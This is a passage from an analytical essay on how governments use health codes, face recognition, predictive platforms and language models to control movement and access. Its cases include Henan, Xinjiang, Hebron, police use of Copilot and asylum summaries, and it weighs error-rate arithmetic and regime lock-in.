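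The red codes kept depositors who had made the journey out of the city, and police removed them and sent them home, according to Phoebe Zhang in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished*. The depositors quickly discovered the operation because they already talked to each other in WeChat groups and saw that the people with red codes all had accounts at the same banks. Someone targeted alone cannot make that comparison. In November 2021 the human rights lawyer Xie Yang said that his code had turned red just before a flight to Shanghai, where he meant to visit the mother of a jailed journalist. Nobody outside the system could tell whether officials had ordered the change, the system had made an error, or he had been in contact with a patient.

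The codes turned red again about two weeks after the punishments. On 8 July nine depositors in different provinces told Sixth Tone that they had red codes although they had not left their cities (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022). Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong, saw hers at 6 a.m. and called Zhengzhou's city hotline two hours later. Within minutes her code was green. One depositor in Shenzhen said he had spent time in a quarantine centre because of his code. *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng Hao, 2022) reported that apps in other provinces displayed a message that Henan rated the user's health risk as high. A rating entered in Henan could therefore keep someone out of buildings in another province.

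Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed technical problems during an upgrade the night before and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m. An ordinary fault would be very unlikely to single out customers of the same banks. But if the June list was still in the system, the upgrade could have reactivated it by accident. Alternatively, somebody may have used the list again because about 400 depositors planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. The public evidence fits both explanations. Either way, the system could still target these depositors after the officials were punished.

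The red codes also did not end the protests. On 10 July hundreds of depositors gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of China's central bank, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying small deposits.

Henan is therefore strong evidence that an entry system is easy to repurpose, but only weak evidence that doing so works against a determined group. It also provides little evidence of what would have happened if a higher authority had approved the plan. The investigators condemned officials for acting without permission and for breaking the province's rules on the health code. China abandoned the health code at the end of 2022, before any court had ruled on whether an authorised use of this kind would have been legal.

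### Xinjiang's platform

The Henan officials repurposed a system that treated most people alike, but police in Xinjiang, in China's far west, built one to find suspects among the general population, which includes 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed public study of this system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it.

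The platform collects data from cameras, some of which recognise faces, from devices that detect nearby phones and computers, from checkpoints, and from the visitor systems of schools and housing compounds. Officials add details such as a person's height and the colour of their car, and the platform links everything to the person's national identity number. It then looks for behaviour its designers considered abnormal, such as leaving one's registered area without police permission, using too much electricity, and "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door". Using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, also counts as suspicious.

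After a match, the app may send an official to investigate the person, or a warning may go straight to a checkpoint. Procurement documents describe checkpoints that receive "predictive warnings" in real time so that police can stop those flagged. Human Rights Watch calls the result a series of virtual fences. Some people are barred from leaving the district where they are registered, entering public places or going abroad. Others are under house arrest, in prison or in political education camps, which held up to a million people by credible estimates at the time. Unlike the blanket restrictions of the Mao era, the platform lets people it classifies as harmless travel to work, which suits an economy that needs workers to move about.

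The platform was less sophisticated than the word "predictive" suggests. Much of it seemed to consist of simple instructions, such as to investigate a driver whose car was registered to somebody else. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared it with five other systems and also concluded that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined detentions. Advanced software identified faces and number plates, but people were treated as dangerous according to crude criteria that officials had written.

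Those criteria created a huge amount of work. One official complained that colleagues' eyes were tired and red from keeping up with the platform. The app gave officials performance scores, and failing to carry out the wider campaign was dangerous, because the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal. Since 2014 the region had sent 200,000 staff of government offices and state companies to visit and monitor residents. Henan needed only five people because adding names from a ready-made list to an existing register is quick. Deciding which of millions of people belonged on a list took a very large number of officials in 2017, and better AI could most plausibly reduce that part of the work.

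Chinese authorities say they need this surveillance to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered serious violence, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. The government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Human Rights Watch found that the app told officials to look for violent videos and for relatives of suicide bombers. But most of the behaviour it flagged had no clear connection with violence, and Chinese law defines extremism so broadly that it covers an "abnormal" beard.

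The researchers examined a November 2017 version of the app and never logged in or connected to the platform's servers. They could see which behaviour the designers wanted to flag, but not how many people the police had detained because of a given rule. Evidence about later years is much thinner. The Chinese government said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps, which it calls vocational training centres, had graduated. Sania and colleagues, who examined most of their sources in the summer of 2025, nevertheless list the platform among the systems that are still expanding.

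### Red Wolf in Hebron

Hebron is a Palestinian city in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. A 1997 agreement left part of the city, H2, under full Israeli control. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live in H2. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes Red Wolf, a face-recognition system at the army's checkpoints there. Its account is based mainly on visits in May 2022 and soldiers' testimony to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans.

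Checkpoint 56 stands on Shuhada Street, between H2 and the part of the city that the Palestinian Authority runs. It has two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras on the outside. Palestinians who enter must stop inside and face the cameras. The system searches its database for the face and shows a soldier the result, including whether the person may pass or is wanted for arrest or questioning. The exit turnstile then opens or stays shut. Because this is a one-to-many search, the person does not have to show a document. One commander said of a regular passer-by that "he's already lit green for me even before he showed me an ID".

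If the system does not recognize a face, it adds the picture to its database without the person's consent, and a soldier can link an identity card to it. Army units competed to add the most new names. A related phone app, Blue Wolf, lets soldiers photograph Palestinians in the street and check whether to detain them, and commanders gave prizes to the units that took the most pictures. Amnesty International thinks it very likely that both tools draw on Wolf Pack, an army database of Palestinians in the West Bank.

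A blacklist such as the Chinese court register stops only the people on it, but the system at Checkpoint 56 may also refuse someone it does not recognise. A missing record can therefore keep a person out as effectively as an adverse one. Eyad, who lives in H2, described this in an Amnesty International press release: "They can tell you that your name is not in the database". A resident can then be unable to get home. Near the closed part of Shuhada Street, the only detour turns a walk of 100 to 200 metres into one of about three kilometres, partly on a steep dirt path.

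Settlers use other roads and do not have to pass these checkpoints, and the databases hold records only on Palestinians. Mistakes in the system therefore do not harm the people whose government runs it, and Palestinians in H2 cannot vote that government out.

The army has described its cameras in Hebron as a "smart city" project that helps soldiers respond to incidents and identify people faster and at lower cost. In response to a wave of stabbings, attempted stabbings and alleged attacks on soldiers and settlers in 2015, the army closed most of H2 to Palestinians who were not registered residents. It responded to Amnesty International's findings by saying that it carried out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. Amnesty International accepts that some Israeli restrictions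 may have had legitimate security aims, but considers them grossly disproportionate and part of a system of apartheid, a charge that Israel rejects.

There is good evidence that Red Wolf exists and works roughly as described. It includes a commander's account, confirmation by two other soldiers who did not serve with him, and residents who passed without showing a document. The evidence that the software decides on its own is weaker. Five residents suspected it, but in the soldiers' accounts somebody still sits at the screen, and Amnesty International writes only that decisions could be automatic.

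Its account ends in early 2023. After the Hamas attack that October, the army put several neighbourhoods of H2 under a curfew for weeks, which did not require face recognition. Soldiers controlled movement in Hebron long before the cameras, but Red Wolf lets them do so faster and records each crossing.

### Face scans at home and on the bus

Most face-recognition gates are unrelated to any security campaign. In July 2026 the city of Siping, in north-east China, began running ten electric buses that passengers can board by showing their face, the first in Jilin province. China Jilin Net's *公交车“刷脸”，咱省首批，在这里实现！* (2026) described them as greener and easier for old people to use. Property managers install similar gates because they are cheaper than guards, and residents like not having to carry a key. The risk is that the equipment can also be used for other purposes. In Moscow, police have used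 the metro's cameras to detain protesters.

China's rules of June 2025 address a narrower problem. Many buildings and businesses gave people no alternative to face recognition. The cyberspace regulator and the police ministry issued the rules jointly. Under Article 10, an organisation may not make face recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and anyone who refuses a face scan must get a reasonable and convenient alternative. The Star's *China tightens security management over facial recognition* (2025) mentions hotel check-ins and housing compound entrances as common sources of complaint.

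Other articles restrict how organisations collect and store face data. Where organisations rely on consent, it must be voluntary and obtained separately. They must keep face data on the device that captured it unless the person agrees or a law provides otherwise. Face recognition cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. Organisations that hold face data on 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities.

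People have won cases against compulsory face recognition. In the best example, a property company in Chongqing put face-recognition gates at the only entrance to a housing compound, and residents had to show their face even if they presented an identity card. A resident named Li sued, and the company argued that it had announced the gates in advance and nobody had objected. The court ordered it to delete Li's face and identity-card data and to provide another way in, because general silence is not individual consent. Yangtse Evening Post's *小区强制“刷脸”进门，业主将物业告上法庭* (2026) reports that the case entered the national database of model cases in September 2026, so other judges can follow it. The ruling rests on an earlier rule, issued by the Supreme People's Court in 2021, that covers exactly this situation.

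Regulators also enforce the newer rules. In July 2026 police in Gansu province found an amusement park whose gates and lockers worked only by facial recognition. They penalised the company and made it destroy the data, according to the state broadcaster's report 央视新闻, *短信被利用、人脸信息乱采……公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026). In Chongqing, the regulator warned and fined a property company that had collected facial data from more than 5,000 customers without proper consent, partly to match them with estate agents for marketing, according to Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026).

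Compliance is still uneven. For Southern Metropolis Daily's *无人值守不刷脸难入场？* (2026), reporters asked several gyms in Guangzhou how a member could get in without a face scan. At a branch of 24/7 Fitness, staff could open the door by hand between 11 a.m. and 9 p.m., but after that members could enter only by face scan. Three other chains let members in with a phone code or a changing password at any hour, so the face scan was clearly not necessary. In August, the same newspaper's *景区年卡强制“刷脸”入园* (2026) reported that scenic parks forced annual pass holders to scan their faces.

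Some local regulations on short-stay rentals have required a face scan even from guests who had their identity cards. *持身份证入住仍需刷脸？*, a 2026 commentary in Yicai, questioned the legal basis of these rules. Article 10 makes an exception for other national regulations, but local ones should not qualify.

Tsinghua University in Beijing shows how easy it is to comply. When it added face recognition to its campus gates in August 2026, the system was opt-in for staff and students, and their cards, phone codes and identity documents still worked. If the scan fails, a guard directs the person to the ordinary lane, according to Jimu News's *清华大学校门将启用人脸识别* (2026).

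It is hard to judge how common violations are. The police reported 38,000 administrative cases in a 2026 campaign, but that total covers every kind of failure to protect networks, data or personal information and does not separate out face recognition. Officials chose the published cases as examples, and the two about face recognition concerned an amusement park and a property company. The rules give people a fairly effective remedy against a landlord or an amusement park, but little against the police, who helped to write the rules, enforce them and can cite public security as grounds for installing cameras.

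Article 11 may even strengthen central control. To reduce the number of private face databases, it encourages organisations to check identity through national services such as the state's population database. This lowers the risk that a business such as a gym leaks its members' face data. But it also means that more private buildings would send identity checks to a state system, which could record each request and, if the government wished, reject it.

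A card or phone code usually relies on the same software and register of residents as a face scan, so it does not provide a fallback. Li in Chongqing gained the right to enter without a face scan. But if the property company or the police removed Li from the register, the card would fail too, and Li would need a guard with the authority to open the gate.

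## What AI adds to the decision, and its errors

The property company in Chongqing had a list of residents, and its gate only had to match Li to it. A government that wants to keep future protesters off trains has a harder problem because nobody has listed them yet. AI can do three jobs for a government: recognise a person who is already on a register, predict which other people are dangerous, or read records and build a case against someone. How often it makes mistakes, and how much they matter, depends mostly on the job.

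### Recognising, predicting and reading

Most of the AI now used at control points recognises people or vehicles. Examples include Red Wolf in Hebron, the British police's face-recognition vans, the number-plate cameras that Flock Safety sells across the United States, and Sfera, the face-recognition system in the Moscow metro. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, repeats a Chinese police newspaper's account of a case in Hangzhou, where the city's system matched a man in the street with a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

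Prediction is less common. The Amsterdam city government's SlimmeCheck estimated which welfare applications might be fraudulent. The Israeli army's Lavender picked out people in Gaza as likely militants and recommended them as targets. The Xinjiang platform was also meant to predict threats, but it relied mostly on simple written rules. Sania and colleagues class Sfera as predictive too, and describe how Moscow police arrested people shortly before large holidays. But those people had joined earlier protests, so the police needed only a list of past protesters and a camera that could find them.

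The newest use of AI is reading records. Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, can summarise an interview, compare witness statements or draft a charge. Shanghai's prosecutors use one alongside the older 206 System, which combines data from police, prosecutors and courts and rates how dangerous a suspect is.

| System | Main job | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| Sfera, Moscow | Recognition | The location of a wanted person |
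| Face-recognition vans, UK | Recognition | A possible match with a suspect |
| Flock Safety cameras, US | Recognition | A vehicle's movements |
| Xinjiang platform | Recognition, then written rules | A person to investigate or stop |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Prediction | A welfare application to investigate |
| Lavender, Gaza | Prediction | A suggested target |
| 206 System, Shanghai | Prediction and checking evidence | Advice on arrest |

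### The calibration dilemma

A model that predicts danger produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the police act. A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more harmless people, who may become angry enough to turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

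The problem is much worse when real threats are rare. Suppose a model scores one million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of harmless people. On average, it flags 9.9 of the ten threats. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. A flagged person has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being a threat. The share of threats in the population, here one in 100,000, is called the base rate, and it matters as much as the model's accuracy.

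The police could raise the threshold. How many more targets they would then miss depends on how well the model separates the two groups. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. The stronger model can classify 99% of each group correctly, and the weaker one 90%.

| Harmless people flagged | Threats found by the stronger model, of ten | Threats found by the weaker model, of ten |
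|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | nearly 10 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 (0.01%) | 8.2 | 1.2 |

With the stronger model, the dilemma is fairly mild, because a strict threshold finds eight of the ten threats and flags only about 100 harmless people. With the weaker model, the police must flag 10,000 harmless people to find about six of the ten threats, and if they can clear only 1,000 people, they miss seven. So the argument depends on how accurately anyone can predict dissent, which Anastasopoulos and Lian do not measure.

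They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". The arithmetic is fixed, but better models could change the numbers that go into it. They argue more convincingly that some of the necessary information may not exist. Someone who joins a protest because the police arrested a friend that morning gave no sign of it the day before, so even a better model could not have predicted it from that day's data.

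People also change their behaviour once they know what the model looks for. They switch to coded language, leave their phones at home or move conversations offline, so a model trained on past behaviour becomes steadily less accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

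Programmable infrastructure increases the penalty for such evasion. In Moscow, a worker who leaves their phone at home to avoid the Amina app loses their registration after a few days. Hiding can also fail. ASPI describes how Chinese police traced people who had covered their faces at the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns and visited them at home.

The officials who supply the data have reasons to distort it. A local official may hide incidents when superiors demand stability, or invent them when superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell the software may overstate its accuracy. A leader who sees a precise-looking score has little way of detecting either problem. Dictators had the same trouble with written reports, but Anastasopoulos and Lian think a number makes a bad report more convincing.

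Their main historical evidence is weaker than the statistics. They describe China's abrupt end to its Covid controls in December 2022 as "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens automated control until people revolt and then suddenly loosens it. These events don't show that a model for predicting dissent failed, because the health code was a tool against infection, economic strain also pushed the government to abandon the controls, and officials in Henan had picked their targets from a list of bank customers.

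### When false alarms matter less

A list-based rule mostly avoids the dilemma because it involves no estimate. For example, a Chinese airline checks an identity number against the court register, or a Russian border guard looks up a conscript. The entry may be wrong or unjust, but the check does not flag 1% of everyone who buys a ticket. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is far more reliable when the state already has a suspect.

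Face recognition software searches a crowd for a few listed people and can mistake anyone for one of them. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the police system wrongly matched more than 2,000 people with possible criminals. Face recognition has improved a great deal since then, but checking document numbers still avoids almost all errors of this kind, which is one reason ticket bans don't need AI.

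The size of the penalty also affects how accurate a model needs to be. If the police arrested 10,000 harmless people to find ten threats, they would fill the cells and enrage many families. But a railway could refuse the same 10,000 people tickets to the capital for one weekend, at almost no expense, and tell them that the trains were full. Each of them would have a small grievance and no obvious way to find the others. Programmable infrastructure makes such refusals easy, so a government can tolerate a much less accurate model for them than it could for arrests.

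Some governments also define a threat so broadly that threats are no longer rare. If 100,000 of the million people hold critical opinions and the government wants to find them all, the 99% model flags 99,000 critics and 9,000 others, so about 92% of the people it flags are critics. The government then has difficulty punishing so many people. Iran installed AI cameras to detect women who break its hijab rules, but women kept breaking the rules.

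A system can frighten people without being accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People who believe that the system detects everything censor themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make obvious mistakes, though people can also learn from a visible mistake that harmless behaviour is risky.

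### Cheap reviewers and shared mistakes

Governments usually deal with false alarms by having a person check each alert. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this creates a bottleneck, because alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive. Whether it does depends on how long each check takes. Checking 10,000 alerts would occupy about six officers for a year if each took an hour, and more than 200 if each took a week. If the model scores everyone again every month, the work could grow twelvefold.

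AI can do much of this checking. If a second system reviews everyone the first one flagged, is also 99% accurate, and makes errors independent of the first system's, about 100 false flags remain. A third such check leaves about one false flag, and the three together still find an average of 9.7 of the ten threats. The police would then have a list of about eleven people, most of them real threats. This seriously weakens the claim that human review must remain a bottleneck.

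The calculation needs independent errors, and AI models tend to make the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 language models on factual claims. Their formula for how often two reviewers accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. The average correlation between the models' answers was about 0.25. With two 1% error rates, the formula gives 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.0099, or about 0.26%. Applied to a million people, that leaves about 2,600 false flags instead of 100.

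A third reviewer may then help very little. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often a larger group will fail together. One plausible cause of a 0.25 correlation is that about 2,500 harmless people have records that look incriminating to any reader, perhaps because they share an address with a suspect. Any additional reviewer would flag them too.

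| AI checks in a row | False flags if errors are independent | False flags if about 2,500 people fool every reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 1 | 2,500 |

Even with correlated errors, the second check removes about three-quarters of the work. But the people it leaves are the ones whose files look worst. A human reviewer will probably find it harder to clear them when two AI systems already agree than if their files had arrived with no opinion attached.

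The 0.25 figure comes from tests on statements that are simply true or false, such as whether sixty-one is larger than seventy-two, using models with error rates well above 1%. It may not apply to police files. Other tests have found anywhere from almost no shared failure to a great deal.

- On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
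- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, though independent errors would have produced less than one such item.
- Forecasting resembles the prediction of threats most closely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
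- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that all the models failed together on 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, but on none of 130 graduate science questions.

Better models do not necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which used the models' internal activity, mixing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but cut shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

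Gorbett and colleagues also propose a partial test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester asks each model about a claim and its opposite, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A police force could ask whether a file shows that someone is dangerous and whether it shows that they are harmless. The test would miss any mistake the models made consistently.

Adding reviewers does not catch a false record if they all rely on it. The Russian reservist at Krasnodar airport had reported to the enlistment office, but the register listed him as not having reported. Any number of excellent models reading that register would have confirmed the ban. A reviewer would need another source, such as the office's visitor log or a phone call to the man. AI agents could make such enquiries cheaply, but somebody would have to give them access and a reason to look for evidence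 in his favour.

### Language models as investigators

Chinese police and prosecutors have adopted language models quickly. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for tasks such as risk prediction and dispatching officers. Weiyuan County in Gansu said its system could analyse suspects' movements. In Anhui province, a case-handling system reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases by 50% to 70%. ASPI, which collected these examples, gives no error rates and warns that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate.

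In the Shanghai prosecutors' system, a prosecutor who decides against prosecution when the model recommends it has to explain why and fill in an approval form. A prosecutor who agrees with the model has to do neither, so leniency takes more work than severity, even though a human formally decides every case. Defence lawyers learn the 206 System's final recommendation but not the data or method behind it. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history.

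OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked for help writing a proposal for a warning system. The system would have compared transport bookings with police records to give early notice when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. OpenAI banned the account and could not confirm that anyone had built the system. Other banned users tried to find out who funded a critical account on X and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT gave them only public information. These cases are good evidence of what some officials want, but OpenAI describes them as individual use, not large-scale adoption by institutions.

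Measured error rates come mainly from Britain. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript. Specialists judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete. Of the caseworkers who answered a survey, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries.

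The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions, but it had removed the faulty 9% of summaries before any caseworker saw them. The pilot therefore did not test the most important risk, that a tired official relies on a summary that leaves out the reason someone fled. It was also small, with 334 cases in the main group and 95 in the comparison group.

The clearest case of a language model's mistake entering a decision about access concerns a football match. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, as West Midlands Police preferred. A later police report supporting the ban cited a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) records that a police interviewee told the inspectorate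 the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told MPs that the force did not use AI for the report, but then admitted that it had (Computing, *West Midlands police admit AI error*).

The order of events casts doubt on that headline's claim that the error caused the ban. The group gave its advice on 16 October, but the report with the invented match is dated 24 October, when the group was due to reconsider. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, thinks the report's inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds. He lists eight and links only the invented match to AI. Another was the claim that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river in Amsterdam, whereas Dutch police said somebody had thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal.

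Cooke blames confirmation bias and notes that not all the material had passed through the force's intelligence staff. Copilot produced a false claim that fitted what the officers already believed, and nobody checked it. The force had people whose job was to check, but it did not involve the officer in charge of intelligence when it prepared the report.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) shows that such errors can hurt or help a suspect. A detail that a model adds to a weak witness statement may lead prosecutors to charge someone they would otherwise have left alone. If a model adds a detail to a strong statement and the defence notices, the witness may lose credibility and a guilty person may go free. The study lists 15 police tasks and 17 risks in England and Wales, but does not measure how often any of the risks occurs.

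In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 75 questions based on Korean police manuals. Police experts and an AI judge scored the answers. The models did poorly, particularly when they had to recommend actions based on facts. But they had no access to the manuals, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. A police force in late 2026 could use a much stronger model and let it search the manuals, so the result is weak evidence of what such a force could achieve.

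### Six systems, and the people meant to check them

Human review is the standard safeguard against all these errors, and the best comparative evidence on how it works in practice comes from the six-system study by Sania and colleagues. They used audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, official statements and investigative journalism to follow Flock Safety's cameras, the British vans, SlimmeCheck, Lavender, the Xinjiang platform and Sfera through ten stages, from the original idea and procurement to testing, oversight and current use. They found features that help authoritarian control in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

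These systems often use data that governments collected for another purpose. Sfera draws on public-service records and passport databases, and the Xinjiang platform connects to data on second-hand cars. Merging data can identify more people, but it also spreads mistakes. Flock Safety's network uses an FBI database, and Sania and colleagues cite reports that many national police databases are routinely out of date or wrong. Merging can also make AI reviewers less independent than they look, because all of them may depend on the same old entry.

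Operators often ignored the rules on human review. The Israeli army said that analysts checked whether each person Lavender identified met the legal criteria for a target. Investigative reports found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly confirming that the person was male, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time. In the United States, police officers must record why they search Flock Safety's data, but many entered reasons so vague that an auditor could not tell whether the search was proper.

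The earlier arithmetic can mislead because it assumes that any human check removes a fixed percentage of false flags, whether the reviewer examines the case or only signs off. A careful reviewer with new information can remove most of them, while one who only confirms that a target is male, as in the 20-second check, removes almost none.

Amsterdam, by contrast, dropped its system, SlimmeCheck. It wrongly flagged applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities more often than others, and tests showed that it performed worse than the existing method. The city had published its test results, and SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems whose operator is known to have formally dismantled it. This is encouraging, but a welfare office that wants accurate decisions has more reason to act on bad results than a security service that wants obedience.

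Six cases cannot show how common any of this is. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation in English, which excludes the most secret ones. They looked for features that help authoritarian control and left those that restrain it for later work, so the study was likely to find more risks than protections. A network of roadside cameras also has little in common with a military targeting system beyond the broad categories the study uses to compare them.

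The finding that regime type matters less than expected also needs qualifying. Bernard (2026) points out in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* that the study links two of its most political categories, control of information and repression before any offence, only to the Chinese and Russian systems. The American and Israeli systems have safeguards that exist mainly on paper. One reading is that democracies have rules that their operators ignore, whereas Russia's biometric data law exempts the police and intelligence services from the start.

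## How control of movement, payments and access could make a regime hard to remove

No system described so far keeps a government in power by itself. The worry is about one government that has many of them. Sania and colleagues conclude that the features that help authoritarian control do not depend on highly accurate or advanced AI, so this worry does not have to wait for better models. The full argument runs like this:

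1. Regimes fall when enough people act against them together, and control points can stop people from doing so.
2. A ruler can cut off officials who might change sides from their money, travel and workplaces within minutes.
3. Automation reduces the number of people whose refusal could stop the ruler.
4. The system becomes hard to remove, so later governments inherit it.
5. All of this lowers the yearly chance of removal so far that the regime is locked in.

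The first four claims are at least partly true. The conclusion does not follow from them alone, because several causes of regime collapse remain even with today's control points.

### Four ways regimes end

Control points affect some of the four causes of instability in *AGI and Lock-in* much more than others. They do almost nothing against a foreign army, but other countries can also unsettle a regime just by being visible. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. Exit bans and lists of approved websites could weaken that effect.

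Control points cannot keep a leader alive either. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if people did not age. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before they grow old and the few who die in office leave successors who change course. During a handover, the register would help whoever controlled it, who might not be the chosen heir.

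New technology can spread new values, as the printing press did for Protestantism. A government can slow the spread of those values by restricting websites, meetings and travel. But these controls matter most against internal rebellion. The table gives made-up risk figures for a regime with a 4% chance of falling each year.

| Cause of removal | Yearly risk without controls | Yearly risk with controls |
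|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | 1% | 1% |
| Ageing and succession | 1% | 1% |
| Technological and social change | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Internal rebellion | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 4% | 2.75% |

Controls that prevent two-thirds of rebellions raise this regime's chance of lasting fifty years from 13% to 25%, but the regime will still probably fall within the lifetime of its younger citizens.

### How one refusal can stop a crowd

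Rebellion is hard to organise because most people will take part only if others do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person will join. One person has threshold 0, another has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. The same reasoning applies to a peaceful protest, since each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

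More generally, let r(t) be the share of people taking part at time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r.

Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. Now nobody will be the second to act, and the riot ends with one broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. A quiet country may therefore be full of people who are nearly ready to protest, and its ruler may not know it.

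A ruler with control over train tickets can create the same gap by keeping one person out of the square.

| What the ruler does | How the others react | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 100 |
| Refuses a ticket to the person with threshold 1 | No change | 1 |
| Refuses a ticket to one person at random | No change | 49.5 on average |
| Refuses a ticket to the person with threshold 1 | Every threshold above 0 falls by one | 99 |
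| Refuses a ticket to the person with threshold 1 | The person with threshold 99 now has threshold 1 | 99 |
| Threatens to freeze protesters' bank accounts | Every threshold rises by one | 0 |

Refusing travel to one well-chosen person almost ends the protest, but a small rise in anger can reverse the effect, even if only one person becomes angrier. If the refused traveller's mother had a threshold of 99, but was now angry enough to join after seeing one other protester, she would take the traveller's place in the sequence and the other 98 people would turn out too.

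Others will get angry only if they know that somebody refused the traveller on purpose. A declined card or a supposedly full train looks like bad luck. The Henan depositors discovered the plan against them because they could compare their red codes in chat groups. A ruler does best by quietly refusing a few of the right people, but the calibration dilemma makes them hard to identify.

The example also exaggerates how much one person matters, because it has exactly one person at each threshold. Suppose instead that a crowd of 100 has two people at each threshold from 0 to 49. If the ruler refuses any one of them, the other 99 will still protest. Refusing ten people at random has only about a 1% chance of stopping the rest. When discontent is this widespread, the ruler has to find both of the people who would start the protest.

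Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found another weakness in the ruler's position. In Granovetter's model people follow their thresholds exactly, but in theirs people sometimes act early or hang back. The probability that someone takes part is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already taking part, and m sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, a person whose threshold is ten points above the current level has about a 12% chance of joining in each round.

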